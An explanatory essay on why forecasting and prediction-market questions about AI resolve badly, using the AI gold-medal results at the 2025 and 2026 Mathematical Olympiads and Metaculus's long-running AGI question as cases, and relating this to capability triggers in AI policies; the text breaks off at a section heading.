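# How forecasting questions about AI fail to settle cleanly, and what this teaches about capability triggers

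## How a forecasting question is written, settled and cancelled

A forecasting question describes a future event exactly enough that somebody can decide afterwards whether it happened, and people answer by giving the probability that it will. Forecasting platforms, prediction markets and private bettors have asked thousands of these questions about artificial intelligence, such as when a system will pass a certain exam, win a certain prize or do a certain job. Many came out Yes although what their writers had in mind never happened, came out No although it did, or ended without an answer.

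AI companies, lawmakers and treaty drafters face the same trouble when they write provisions that take effect once an AI system can do some stated thing. Writing such a provision is nearly the same task as writing a forecasting question, but more is at stake than a forecaster's score.

Among the best-known platforms, Metaculus collects probabilities from its members, combines them into a community forecast and scores each forecaster once it knows the outcome, with no betting. Manifold is a prediction market that uses play money. On Kalshi and Polymarket, people trade for real money, typically in contracts that pay $1 if the event happens, so a price of 54 cents amounts to a forecast of 54%. All four platforms issue scores or payments only after the resolution, the official decision on the outcome.

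### The parts of a question

Here is an invented question about AI:

> Will AI be able to do a bookkeeper's job by the end of 2028?
>
> This question resolves Yes if, before January 1, 2029, the public LedgerBench leaderboard lists an AI system that closed at least 90% of the test's 500 sets of company accounts without error. Otherwise it resolves No. The platform's administrators will decide.

LedgerBench is a fictional test, run by a university group that publishes the scores. The first line of the question is the headline, and the rest is the resolution criteria, the written conditions that decide the outcome. These name a deadline, a resolution source (here, the leaderboard) and a resolver (the person or body that applies the criteria).

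Most people read a question's headline, but the headline does not decide how the question settles. Polymarket's *Resolution* page warns traders that a market's title describes the question while the rules define how it resolves. Scott Alexander, who writes about prediction markets in his column *Mantic Monday*, calls the criteria the small print and gives the example of a market on whether Iran's Supreme Leader would be out of power by a certain date. The criteria would count him as out if something prevented him from fulfilling his duties, so being stuck in a lift for half an hour during an important meeting might qualify.

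The question's author wants to know about bookkeeping and uses the LedgerBench score as a measurable proxy. One reason not to ask about bookkeeping directly is the clairvoyance test, which Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* take from the political scientist Philip Tetlock. A question passes if a clairvoyant who looked into the future could say definitively whether its criteria came true. The guidelines give "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?" as one example of a question that struggles to pass, because it is unclear how to define an AI's goal or tell one type from another. Metaculus advises authors to break such a theme into several narrow questions that somebody can check.

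The other reason is the work needed to resolve a question. Metaculus rejects any question that would take its administrators more than about fifteen minutes to resolve, unless it is important enough to justify the effort. Reading a number off a leaderboard takes one minute, while finding out whether AI can do a bookkeeper's job might take a panel of accountants a month. The limit therefore pushes authors towards published numbers, whether or not those numbers are good stand-ins for the capability in question.

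The LedgerBench question easily passes the clairvoyance test, since a clairvoyant would just read the leaderboard on the last day of 2028. The test establishes that the criteria have a definite answer, but not that the answer has much to do with bookkeeping.

Ordinary words can also make a question hard to settle. *Types of specification problems in forecasting*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a 2016 bet between Michael Dickens and Buck Shlegeris on whether some restaurant would regularly sell a dish made mainly of cultured animal product for under $100 by the end of 2021. Near the deadline, it was unclear what counted as a restaurant or as regularly selling the dish, and an arbiter had to settle the bet.

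A question's writer may name a source because they want to know what that particular body will publish, or because they want to know the truth and accept the source as a good enough approximation. Metaculus concedes that in many cases it is unclear which the writer meant. By default, if its administrators judge a source "defunct, obsolete, or inadequate", they try to find a functional equivalent, unless the question forbids it. Kalshi's January 2025 rulebook similarly lets it name a new source even after trading has begun. Replacing the source often works for a count of deaths or an unemployment rate. It is harder for an AI test, because 90% on LedgerBench and 90% on a rival bookkeeping test could reflect very different levels of skill.

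A question's deadline applies to a specific event. Under the criteria above, the score must appear on the leaderboard before January 1, 2029. If a system takes the test on December 20, 2028 and the university group posts the result on January 4, 2029, the question resolves No, even though the capability existed and had been measured before the deadline.

Platforms differ in who resolves a question. On Metaculus, only administrators do, except for a few important questions that go to a Resolution Council, a person or group the platform appoints to decide. On Manifold, whoever created the market resolves it using their own judgment, and moderators overturn the result only in exceptional circumstances. Kalshi settles its own contracts, and its Outcome Review Committee has the final say in cases that go to review. On Polymarket, anyone can post a bond and propose an outcome, which stands unless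 somebody disputes it. Cases disputed twice go to a vote by holders of a certain cryptocurrency token.

### Ambiguous and annulled

When the resolver cannot answer Yes or No, Metaculus either resolves the question as Ambiguous or annuls it. According to its FAQ, a question is Ambiguous when "the state of the world, the truth of the matter, is too uncertain". Metaculus annuls a question when "a key assumption of the question was overturned", and describes these cases as "situations where reality is clear but the question is not".

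In the LedgerBench example, suppose the leaderboard lists a score of 91%, a rival accuses the company of cheating, and the company denies it. If no one can establish what happened, the question resolves as Ambiguous. Suppose instead that the university group splits LedgerBench into an easy and a hard version, and a system passes 90% on the easy one only. Everyone agrees on the facts, but the criteria were written for a single test, so Metaculus might annul the question.

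Metaculus does not score questions that are annulled or resolved as Ambiguous. It introduced annulment only in April 2023 and used Ambiguous for both cases before then, so an older question with that label may have had either an unclear outcome or unclear wording.

Metaculus may cancel an ambiguous question rather than pick the more reasonable answer. It compares the criteria to a legal contract, which forecasters rely on when they agree to take part. If two forecasters read the text carefully and reach different but reasonable interpretations, resolving the question Yes or No gives one of them a bad score through no fault of their own. Their forecasts were also poor information, since they were answering different questions. Metaculus is also reluctant to clarify an open question, because a clarification that changes the meaning can unfairly hurt people who forecast on the old reading. It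 is most willing to clarify early, before many scores depend on the wording.

The public learns nothing from an annulled question, however much work went into the forecasts, and Metaculus calls such outcomes disappointing and unsatisfying.

Markets must also decide how to distribute the money when a question is cancelled or cannot be settled. When Manifold cancels a market, which it calls resolving to N/A, it returns the stakes and takes back the profits of anyone who had already sold. If Kalshi cannot determine an outcome, it may pay out at the last traded price, so a contract last sold at 10 cents pays 10 cents to those who backed the event and 90 cents to those who bet against it. Polymarket has a rarely used outcome for cases that fit neither answer, in which each side's token pays 50 cents. These rules affect what a rational trader should pay, as the arithmetic further down shows.

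### Five ways for a question to fail

A question can fail by getting a wrong answer, no answer, or an answer that no longer interests anyone. The examples in this table are invented and all concern the LedgerBench question.

| Failure | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Too loose | The criteria are met without the intended event | A system scores 92% because the answers had leaked into its training data, and it fails on real companies' accounts |
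| Too strict | The intended event occurs without meeting the criteria | Thousands of firms hand their books to AI, but no developer bothers to enter LedgerBench |
| Vanished source | Nobody can consult the named source any longer | The university group loses its funding in 2027 and takes the leaderboard offline |
| Drifting test | The test keeps its name but stops measuring what it did | The group swaps in 500 harder sets of accounts, with fraud hidden in them |
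| Overtaken question | Events make the question pointless | A system scores 97% a week after the question opens, with two years of forecasting still to run |

A question can also be overtaken before it opens. Metaculus once asked whether Facebook would introduce a feature before 2026 to explain its news feed recommendations. Facebook had introduced one before the question opened, but the question's author did not know this, and the question resolved as ambiguous.

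The first two failures involve a mismatch between what the criteria literally require and what the author wanted to find out. *Mantic Monday* recounts a case from outside AI, a Polymarket contract on whether Russia would capture the Ukrainian town of Myrnohrad. The contract's source was the maps of the Institute for the Study of War, a research group. Hours before the resolution, the institute's map falsely showed the town in Russian hands. Polymarket resolved the contract as Yes, the false advance disappeared from the map, and the institute said it had not approved the edit that showed it. The question was too loose because one bad map edit could settle it.

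In January 2026 the United States bombed Venezuela, captured its president and announced that it would run the country. A Polymarket contract on whether America would invade resolved No, because the criteria defined an invasion as an offensive meant to establish control over some part of Venezuela. Traders who had bet on Yes made the opposite complaint, that the criteria were too strict. Reasonable people can disagree about that, because it depends on how they interpret "invade" in the headline.

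A question writer can usually reduce one of these errors by accepting more of the other. Raising the LedgerBench bar from 90% to 99% would let fewer systems pass by luck or leaked answers, but it would also exclude more systems that are competent. Adding a second condition, such as a successful trial at ten real companies, has the same two effects. More detail helps up to a point. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful* observed that even on Metaculus, the official answer sometimes differs from a fairly clear common-sense one because of what most people agree is a technicality. The same commenter thought the average Manifold market was far too vague, but expected many people to stop writing questions if they had to match Metaculus's precision.

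### Why a forecast is not the probability of the event

Write E for the event the author cares about (an AI that can do a bookkeeper's job by the end of 2028) and Y for a Yes resolution. For the moment, assume the question always gets a Yes or a No. A Yes can come about with the event or without it, so

P(Y) = P(E) × P(Y | E) + P(not E) × P(Y | not E)

where P(Y | E) means the probability of a Yes given that the event happens. Criteria that are too strict pull P(Y | E) below 1. Criteria that are too loose push P(Y | not E) above 0.

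Now take a forecaster who is 90% sure that AI will be able to do the job in time. She thinks that, if it can, there is a 60% chance that a good enough score reaches the leaderboard before the deadline. She also allows a 5% chance of a qualifying score without the real ability. Then

P(Y) = 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.54 + 0.005 = 0.545

She should enter 54.5%. Anyone who sees only the headline and the number will conclude that she thinks AI bookkeeping is about as likely as not, when she would be surprised if it didn't arrive.

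Different values of P(E) can produce the same forecast. A second forecaster might give AI bookkeeping only a 50% chance, with a 99% chance that the leaderboard shows it if it happens and a 10% chance of a false Yes if it doesn't. His forecast is 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.10, which is also 0.545, although the two forecasters differ by forty percentage points on AI bookkeeping. Recovering P(E) from a forecast requires the forecaster's other two probabilities, which platforms do not normally collect.

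The resolution has the same weakness as the forecast. On the first forecaster's numbers, a Yes should leave her 99% sure that the event happened (0.54/0.545). But a No should only lower her confidence from 90% to 79%, because the total chance of a No is 0.455, and 0.36 of that comes from cases where AI can do the job but the leaderboard fails to show it. After a No, her forecast will get a middling score and the question will be recorded as No, even though she would be right to go on believing that the event probably happened.

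All this assumes that the forecaster read the resolution criteria. Some forecasters surely answer the headline question instead, and a community forecast that combines both kinds of answer estimates neither P(E) nor P(Y).

### How annulment biases the record

Cancelling a flawed question leaves everyone's points unchanged, but it can still do harm if cancellation is related to the outcome. With AI tests, there is good reason to expect that it is. Once leading systems score near the maximum, a test no longer separates them (this is called saturation), and its makers have less reason to keep it going. So the leaderboard needed to settle a question about high scores is most likely to disappear when the answer would have been Yes.

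Suppose that E has probability 0.5, and that the platform annuls the question 40% of the time when E happens but only 5% of the time when it does not. To keep this problem apart from the previous one, suppose also that every question which survives gets the right answer. The chance that E happens and the question survives is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30. The chance that E does not happen and the question survives is 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475. Together these make 0.775, and so

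P(E | scored) = 0.30 / 0.775 ≈ 0.39

A forecaster who thinks the event has an even chance gets her best expected score by entering about 39%. This is easy to check with the Brier score, a common way to grade forecasts. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting Yes as 1 and No as 0, so lower is better. If she enters q, her expected penalty is 0.30 × (1 − q)² + 0.475 × q², where 0.30 and 0.475 are the chances that the question settles as Yes and as No. Annulled cases add nothing. The penalty is smallest at q = 0.30/0.775, or about 0.39. Her expected penalty is about 0.194 if she enters 0.5 and about 0.184 if she enters 0.39, so she gets a small reward for entering a number that is not her real estimate of the event's probability.

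On a market, the answer depends on the refund rule. If the market returns all stakes, as Manifold does, the fair price is again about 39% of the full payout, because traders gain or lose money only when the question settles. If an undecided contract instead pays 50 cents on each side, the annulled cases, which have a total probability of 0.225, move the price closer to 50 cents. The price is then 0.30 + 0.225 × 0.5 = 0.4125, or about 41 cents. So the same belief about AI can produce 50%, 41% or 39%, depending on how the platform treats questions that fail to settle.

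Across many questions, this distorts the historical record. If a hundred thousand questions had these probabilities, half the events would occur, but only 39% of the scored questions would resolve Yes. Anyone who checked the forecasts against only the scored questions would conclude that AI had advanced more slowly than it did, and that forecasts of 50% had been too high. If most of the annulled questions would otherwise have resolved No, the error would be reversed.

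In the extreme case, a question's only realistic outcomes are Yes and annulment, and Metaculus lists this as one of its reasons for annulling. If every case without the event ends in annulment, the formula gives P(E | scored) = 1 however unlikely the event is, so the best strategy is to forecast as close to 100% as the platform permits.

### Capability triggers

A capability trigger is a provision that imposes a duty, restriction or payment once somebody finds that an AI system can do a stated thing, or once a proxy for that ability reaches a set level. It has the same parts as a forecasting question. For example, a company policy might require stronger security if a model could help an amateur make a dangerous virus. That capability is the headline, and the criterion might be a score above 70% on a test of laboratory know-how, with the company's evaluation report as the source, the model's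 release as the deadline and a safety committee as the resolver. If the criterion is too strict, the provision does not apply even though the feared capability is present, which is a missed trigger. A criterion that is too loose produces a false trigger, and the company is restricted although the capability is absent. If P(Y | E) were 0.6, as in the bookkeeping example, the policy would fail to catch a dangerous model four times in ten. Tests of dangerous skills can also vanish, drift or saturate like other tests, but a company cannot just annul the question, because it still has to decide whether to release the model.

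## One event under several sets of rules: AI at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad

In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that one of its AI models had earned a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the most prestigious mathematics contest for school students. Forecasters had been betting since 2022 on whether an AI would do this, on several platforms and under several sets of rules. Some of their questions resolved Yes and others No because their wording differed, even though all concerned the same two results.

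### What the two companies did

Contestants at the olympiad get three problems on each of two days, with four and a half hours a day. They must write full proofs. Each problem is worth seven points, so a perfect score is 42. About 8% of contestants win gold, and the cutoff changes from year to year. In 2025 it was 35 points, the equivalent of five complete solutions.

AI had come close a year earlier. Luong and Lockhart (2025) report in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 solved four of the 2024 problems, for 28 points and a silver-medal score. But experts first had to translate the problems into formal languages such as Lean, which let a computer check every step of a proof. The systems then ran for two to three days. In 2025, an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think worked from the official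 problem text, wrote its proofs in ordinary language and finished within the contest's time limit. It solved five problems, for 35 points.

Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) reports that only Google had officially entered. OpenAI tested its own model on the same problems and published its results first, on July 19. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* quotes OpenAI's announcement, which describes two sessions of four and a half hours without tools or internet access. OpenAI arranged its own grading. Its model solved the same five problems as Google's.

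The olympiad's coordinators marked Google's proofs by the criteria they use for students. They confirmed that the proofs were complete and correct but, as Luong and Lockhart note, did not validate the system that produced them. A comment in *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* adds that no formal agreements or regulations governed AI participation that year. The public therefore had to rely on the companies' statements about how long the models ran, whether anyone helped them and when the developers had finished building them. Several of the forecasting questions set conditions on these points.

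### A bet with two deadlines

The best-known of these questions grew out of a bet between Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two AI safety researchers who disagree about how sudden the arrival of powerful AI will be. They exchanged predictions in November 2021, and Christiano wrote them up in February 2022 in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. Christiano gave less than an 8% chance that an AI would win gold at any olympiad from 2022 to 2025, while Yudkowsky gave more than 16%.

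Christiano and Yudkowsky bet credibility instead of money, and Christiano measured it in bits. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain log₂(0.16/0.08) = 1 bit, because he had given that outcome a 16% chance and Christiano had given it 8%. If none did, Christiano would gain log₂(0.92/0.84), or about an eighth of a bit, because he had given that outcome 92% and Yudkowsky 84%. Christiano added that neither of them had thought very carefully about the olympiad, so it would be reasonable for onlookers not to update much either way.

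Yudkowsky and Christiano never quite agreed on what they were predicting. Both started from the IMO Grand Challenge, which is to build an AI that wins gold. Its rules require the developers to release the AI as open source before the first day of the contest. Yudkowsky called this a "foolish little real-world obstacle" that could stop people from judging the prediction true even if the capability existed. He restated his forecast as one about "the technical capability existing by end of 2025". Christiano instead summarized the bet as being about an AI "made before the IMO" winning gold under the contest's time limits.

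Suppose a company had finished a model in October 2025 that solved the July problems in November. Yudkowsky could have claimed a win, because his wording required only that the technical capability exist by the end of the year, but Christiano could have denied it, since his required an AI built before the olympiad.

The description of the Manifold market on the bet, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, included both men's statements. The market would resolve Yes if either of them acknowledged that an AI had succeeded. Its creator later explained that he would give them time to agree, but would resolve it Yes if they still disagreed. The market's standard was therefore looser than either man's own.

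Traders found more gaps in the rules. Around the start of 2025, in the comments under *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, they argued over whether OpenAI's new o3-mini model could settle the market immediately by taking the 2024 exam. Supporters pointed out that the bet covered several olympiads and that Yudkowsky had spoken only of technical capability. Opponents answered that the AI had to predate the olympiad it took, because otherwise it might have seen the solutions in training. Christiano replied that he would now judge only on the 2025 contest.

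### Christiano's clarifications

Christiano then explained in detail how he would judge the result, in a comment under *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. *Forecasting newsletter #6/2025* (2025) reported this in early June 2025, before the contest. The comment is far longer than the bet, and in it he repeatedly says he doubts a particular complication will come up, as most of them didn't.

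**Time limits.** The system had to finish each day's three problems within four and a half hours. If a company reported times only for the problems its system had solved, Christiano would assume that the system had divided its time equally among the day's unsolved problems until it solved one. For example, if it solved one problem almost at once, the other two would get two and a quarter hours each, so a two-hour solution would count but a three-hour one would not. If the company reported no times and would not clarify, and the system's design seemed to benefit from very large amounts of computing, he would assume it had taken too long. A time limit like this would have ruled out Google's 2024 systems even with a perfect score. In 2025 both companies reported keeping to the contest's hours, so the limit caused no trouble.

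Christiano's rules counted only complete solutions, whereas students can earn points for incomplete work, and those points can decide a medal. The 2025 models did not need partial credit, because their five complete solutions earned exactly the 35 points required for gold. If the cutoff had been 36, they would have missed gold under Christiano's rules, even with a point for a start on the sixth problem.

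Christiano expected companies to grade their own proofs and said he would accept their conclusion if it looked defensible to him. He did not want to argue over whether a proof deserved six points or seven. Such a dispute could have decided whether OpenAI's model reached gold, since one lost point would have left it at 34, below the cutoff. But the bet did not depend on OpenAI's score, because it needed only one successful AI and Google's had an officially marked 35.

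**Formal proofs.** The AI could write its proofs in ordinary language or in a formal one. A human could translate the problem into a formal language for it, as long as the translation wouldn't meaningfully help a student. For example, if the problem asked for a number and a proof that it was right, the AI had to find the number itself. OpenAI's and Google's models both wrote in ordinary language, so nobody had to apply the translation rule.

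The rules let a system try many proofs internally but required it to choose one for grading. A company could not make a hundred attempts of four and a half hours each and report the best. Deep Think explores several possible solutions in parallel before giving a final answer, which the rules allow. If a hundred companies tried separately, one success would be enough for a Yes.

The AI's software and settings had to be chosen before the exam, and nobody could adjust them after seeing the problems. Outsiders can rarely check this, so Christiano decided to give a company the benefit of the doubt if it made its attempt less than a week after the olympiad and there was no clear sign of tampering. The contest was scheduled to end on July 20; OpenAI published on July 19 and Google on July 21.

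The time limit and the presumption about when the model was built mattered most, because Christiano could use them to decide how to treat claims he could not verify. He thought the difference between the two deadlines caused the most confusion, and he said he would have given about 10%, not 8%, to a version that let an AI attempt the 2025 problems until December. Christiano would not have loved it if Yudkowsky had claimed victory on such an attempt, but he would have thought it "not crazy". The results came in July and satisfied both men's wordings, so nobody had to choose between the two versions.

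The market stood at 45% at one point after the clarifications appeared. According to a comment under *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, it jumped to 93% on OpenAI's announcement. It resolved Yes after Christiano confirmed that he had lost.

### How the other questions came out

The table gives the market on the bet alongside four other questions about an AI winning gold, with the clause that decided each.

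| Question | Deciding clause | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Manifold's main market | Christiano or Yudkowsky acknowledges that an AI has succeeded | Yes, with Christiano confirming |
| Manifold's real-money version | The same clause, which Manifold found too weak for real money | Cancelled on December 9, 2024 |
| Manifold's market on publicly accessible AI | People outside the company can run the AI before the olympiad | No, on July 29, 2025 |
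| Polymarket's 2025 market | The IMO Grand Challenge or the AIMO Prize shows that an AI has won | Traded at 99.9 cents for No at the end |
| Metaculus' open-source question | The AI is open source | Still open in November 2025 |

Manifold ran a real-money version of *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* under its sweepstakes scheme, using the same description as the play-money original. It cancelled the real-money version seven months before the olympiad. A trader who asked why was told that the criteria were "not really good enough for a sweepstakes market" and that the platform had launched it in haste. Judging by what happened to the play-money version, it would have resolved Yes.

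Manifold had reason to worry, because when two named people decide the outcome, traders have to predict those people's opinions as well as the progress of AI. One trader complained that such a market rests largely on "vibes". Yet in July the judges used their discretion to reach a quick answer that matched the headline. It helped that the result was clear and the man who confirmed it was conceding his own defeat. The same wording would have been harder to apply to a narrower result, or with a judge who had bet on the other side.

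*Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025) had a fairly lenient condition. The AI had to be publicly known before the contest, and there had to be credible evidence that some people unaffiliated with its developer had been able to run it and produce the solutions. OpenAI's and Google's experimental models did not qualify. The market's creator resolved it No after looking at *MathArena*, a project that tests public models on new competitions before the problems can enter their training data. *MathArena* (2025) reports scores below 40% on the 2025 olympiad, or fewer than 17 of 42 points.

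A trader objected that people should have time to try clever prompts on existing models, citing a new paper on getting better results from them. The question's author answered that the researchers had given the model hints and sampled solutions many times. He argued that anyone who knows the answers can nudge a model towards them, and in the extreme case could put the solution in the prompt and ask the model to repeat it. He said that if one prompting method took a current model to gold in 2025 and then to gold or near-gold in 2026, he would pay every Yes bettor twice what they would have won.

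The author also asked for public access because, as he had explained earlier, he wanted as little information as possible to pass from the exam to the model. A model that outsiders could already use before the exam could not have trained on it. Public access was thus partly a proxy for a clean test, and OpenAI's and Google's models may well have passed a clean test even though no one outside the companies could use them. The author had considered asking instead whether an AI would produce its solutions on the days of the exam, and the market might have resolved Yes on that wording, but he found it less elegant.

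### Prizes as resolution sources

Polymarket's 2025 market attracted about $1 million in trading. Its rules first state that it resolves Yes if any AI gets a gold medal at the olympiad by the end of the year. They then list two resolution sources, the IMO Grand Challenge and the AIMO Prize, and state that the market resolves Yes if either shows that an AI has won "the challenge/prize".

Both sources set conditions that the market's headline omits. The Grand Challenge requires open-source release before the contest. The AIMO Prize, a $5 million award from the trading firm XTX Markets, goes to the first "publicly shared AI" to perform at gold standard, according to *Will an AI win the 5 million AI Math Olympiad prize*, an earlier market on the prize alone. A private model could therefore score 42 out of 42 and qualify for neither. Near the deadline, five months after Google's certified gold,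 traders were paying 99.9 cents for No.

A Yes trader could have pointed to the opening sentence, which covers any AI and doesn't require it to be shared, while a No trader could have answered that the sources determine the outcome. By naming the prizes, the market's writer brought back the open-source condition that Yudkowsky had rejected in 2021.

Kalshi made the same choice more openly. Under the public summary of Kalshi's *AI wins IMO gold medal this year*, the market resolves Yes if an AI has won the gold medal. The Grand Challenge's committee and XTX Markets verify the outcome. The contract terms in Kalshi's *IMOAI* define the bet as being on "the outcome of the IMO Grand Challenge and the AIMO Prize". Read strictly, the contract covers two prizes, and the olympiad matters only because they use it as their exam.

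An organisation that awards a prize is a useful resolution source because it has experts and published rules and will announce any winner. If the question is about capability, that announcement is good evidence of Yes. But the organisation has no duty to report that somebody met the standard without qualifying for the prize, so its silence is poor evidence of No.

An open-source condition can also suit the purpose of a question. Someone worried about criminals using AI has good reason to ask when anyone will be able to download a model with a given capability, and a gold medal won by a private model in 2025 should not count. The problem on Polymarket was that a person could read the headline, and even the first sentence of the rules, without learning that the condition existed.

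Metaculus asked when an open-source AI would win gold, stating the open-source condition in the headline. The question was still open in November 2025, and the community's median forecast was August 28, 2026.

Metaculus had already resolved a similar question, *When will an AI win a Gold Medal in the International Olympiad* (qumeric, 2022), about the informatics olympiad, where school students solve programming problems. It resolved to February 3, 2025, almost ten months before the community's forecast of November 28. There is no informatics olympiad in February, so the resolver must have accepted a result on an earlier contest's problems. This fits a comment by a trader on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, who said that Metaculus' informatics rules let a new model attempt the most recent contest as long as it had not seen the questions.

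Under Christiano's rules, a model that took the 2024 mathematics exam in early 2025 would not have counted. The informatics rule lets a question settle sooner and does not require a company to have a model ready in exam week, but the resolver has to trust the developer about what was in the training data.

### Perfect scores in 2026, and a lower price

AI systems scored full marks at the next olympiad, held in Shanghai in July 2026. *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) reports that dots-note-3.0, a model from the Chinese social media company RedNote, solved all six problems. Huawei's system Celia also scored the full 42 points, according to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*. The companies received the problems only after the students had taken the exam and had to submit solutions within a set time.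 RedNote said that it prohibited human intervention during testing and that the olympiad's organisers graded the solutions. Seven of the 666 human contestants got full marks.

The investor Deedy Das also gave the problems to four leading models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI, and reported that each scored 42. Das concluded that the frontier of AI had "officially moved well past IMO math".

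In November 2025, Polymarket opened a new market, *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026*, which kept the earlier market's wording and sources but moved the deadline to the end of 2026. About a month before the Shanghai olympiad, a Yes contract cost 82 cents. After the perfect scores, the market showed a probability of between 15% and 22%. The price had fallen by about three quarters even though the evidence that AI could do what the market's title described had become overwhelming.

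The formula from the previous section explains this. Once everyone knows that the event E has occurred, P(E) is 1 and the price is P(Y | E), the chance that the resolver will count it. After July, then, traders were betting only on the wording. The page's commentary suggests they doubted that grading an AI's proofs after the contest amounts to winning a medal, since only students under 20 can formally compete. If that reading is right, no AI can ever win a medal as a contestant, and the market can resolve Yes only through the two prizes. The exact prices are weak evidence, though, because people had traded only about $10,000 in total, and a few traders could have moved them.

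The 2026 results also bear on the open-source question. RedNote said it would release dots-note-3.0 as open source "in the near future", but gave no date. *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents*, by the coding-agent company Cline, describes a test in which DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 30 on the 2026 problems under blind grading, one point above that year's gold cutoff. Anyone can download that model's weights, the numbers that training produced. To settle a question about open-source AI with this result, a resolver would have to decide whether downloadable weights make a model open source and whether a company's own test is enough to "win" gold.

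### How little a correct Yes can mean

People may have learned less than they expected even from the market that resolved as its author intended. The research group Epoch AI argues in *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) that the 2025 gold medals revealed little about progress in AI's mathematical ability, mainly because of bad luck in the choice of problems.

Epoch AI relies on difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, on a scale where 5 is easy and 50 is "brutal". The five problems the models solved were rated 5, 15, 15, 20 and 25. The sixth was rated 50, which Chen had given to only two other olympiad problems since 2000. An olympiad usually has two easy, two medium and two hard problems, but the 2025 exam unusually had none rated between 25 and 50, the range that would have been most useful for testing new abilities.

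AI had already solved problems in the lower range. In 2024 AlphaProof solved a problem rated 40, and in May 2025 Google announced that Deep Think had solved one rated 30 from the US national olympiad. Even a public model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, solved the 2025 problem rated 25 when *MathArena* gave it several attempts. Epoch AI read the new proofs and found that most took the same straightforward approach as a human solution. On the easiest problem, a person can see at a glance that removing a line leaves a smaller version of the same figure, but the models needed paragraphs of algebra.

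The group does credit the models with greater reliability. Each had one submission per problem and produced five proofs without a logical gap, though no program can automatically check a proof written in ordinary language. Crediting them with this seems a larger concession than the article's title suggests. The two experimental models scored 83% on the exam, while public models scored below 40%, and for most practical purposes a system that usually gets a proof right is much more useful than one that sometimes does. The group's argument also depends on one coach's ratings, which Epoch AI acknowledges are subjective. But the argument is persuasive on the narrower point that a gold medal was weak evidence of any new kind of reasoning.

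In 2022, Christiano wrote that a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%. By July 2025, the silver medal of 2024 and the results of that spring had already provided some of that evidence, so there was less to learn from the resolution itself.

He had also worried from the start that gold was a poor measure of what he had in mind, because some olympiads contain several problems that suit a machine, and an AI might win gold in one of those years without being able to solve the hardest kind. He was more confident that AI would still fail on the hardest problems, and he gave it less than a 4% chance of solving the hardest problem at any olympiad from 2022 to 2025. Under his rule for choosing that problem, the hardest in 2025 was number six, the one rated 50. Neither OpenAI's model nor Google's solved it, and the perfect scores of 2026 didn't count because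 his forecast ended with the 2025 olympiad.

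## Long-running questions about general AI whose tests disappeared or aged

Questions about when AI will become generally intelligent can't rely on a regular event like the mathematical olympiad, which takes place every July. The best known, which opened on Metaculus in 2020, is when the first "weakly general" AI system will be "devised, tested, and publicly announced". It was still open in February 2026, but by then the contest behind one of its four tests had closed, and several people who had helped develop another test no longer believed that it measured common sense.

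Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI that can do most of the intellectual work a person can. Metaculus instead defines it as a single system that can pass four tests that a typical college-educated person could easily complete.

| Test | What the system must do | What it stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Turing test | Reliably pass a test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | Conversation |
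| Winograd schemas | Score at least 90% on a "robust version" of a set of pronoun puzzles | Common sense |
| SAT mathematics | Match the 75th percentile of students on a US college entrance exam from about 2015–2020, working from images of the pages | Mathematical reasoning |
| Montezuma's Revenge | Explore all 24 rooms of this Atari game after less than 100 hours of play | Learning something new |

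The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reported in 2023 that the community's estimated date had moved from 2050 to October 2042 and then to January 2026. By mid-2024 the estimate was 2027. January 2026 passed without the question resolving, although AI had improved greatly by then.

### A Turing test modelled on a dead prize

In a Turing test, a judge exchanges messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. The Loebner Prize, launched in 1990, was an annual contest of this kind. The most human-like program each year won a bronze medal. The contest also offered a silver medal and $25,000 for the first program that the judges could not distinguish from a person, but no program won them.

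The contest had already ended when Metaculus opened its question. The organisers last held it in its traditional form in September 2018. In 2019, its final year, they replaced the panel of judges with members of the public, including schoolchildren, who knew they were talking to programs.

The criterion can still be met because it requires passing a test "of the type" that would win silver, not winning the medal itself. But the contest's format varied, with judges getting five minutes for each pair of conversations in 2008 and 2009 and 25 minutes from 2010. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)*, a post from May 2023, reconstructs the 2018 final. Four judges questioned four programs over four rounds, each questioning one program and one human per round. To win silver, a program had to fool half of the judges.

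Metaculus' administrators later interpreted the criterion more narrowly, as an adversarial test with reasonably well-informed judges, because transcripts showed that judges had asked chatbots Winograd schema questions. Judges in such a test try to expose the machine and can keep probing any weakness. *On the Loebner Silver Prize* argues that this makes the Turing test the hardest of the four.

Even with good judges, a panel of four gives a noisy result. Suppose a program is so human-like that each judge can only guess, and so picks it as the human half the time. The chance that at least two of four judges do so is

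1 − (0.5⁴ + 4 × 0.5⁴) = 11/16

or about 69%. A perfect imitation would therefore fail almost a third of the time. A much weaker program that each judge picks only 21% of the time would still fool at least two judges in about one contest in five. The word "reliably" in the criterion guards against such luck, but it also means that somebody must pay for several contests or a larger one.

The end of the prize affected other questions too, and Metaculus resolved one that depended on it as ambiguous. Metaculus' *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?* drew 791 forecasters. By December 2024 it had closed with the community forecast at 60% and was awaiting resolution. Another question asked how many years would separate the passing of the silver test from the arrival of AGI, and in October 2025 the median answer was 1.33 years. If nobody holds a silver-type test until years after a system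 could pass it, the measured gap will be too short.

### Why 73% may not be enough

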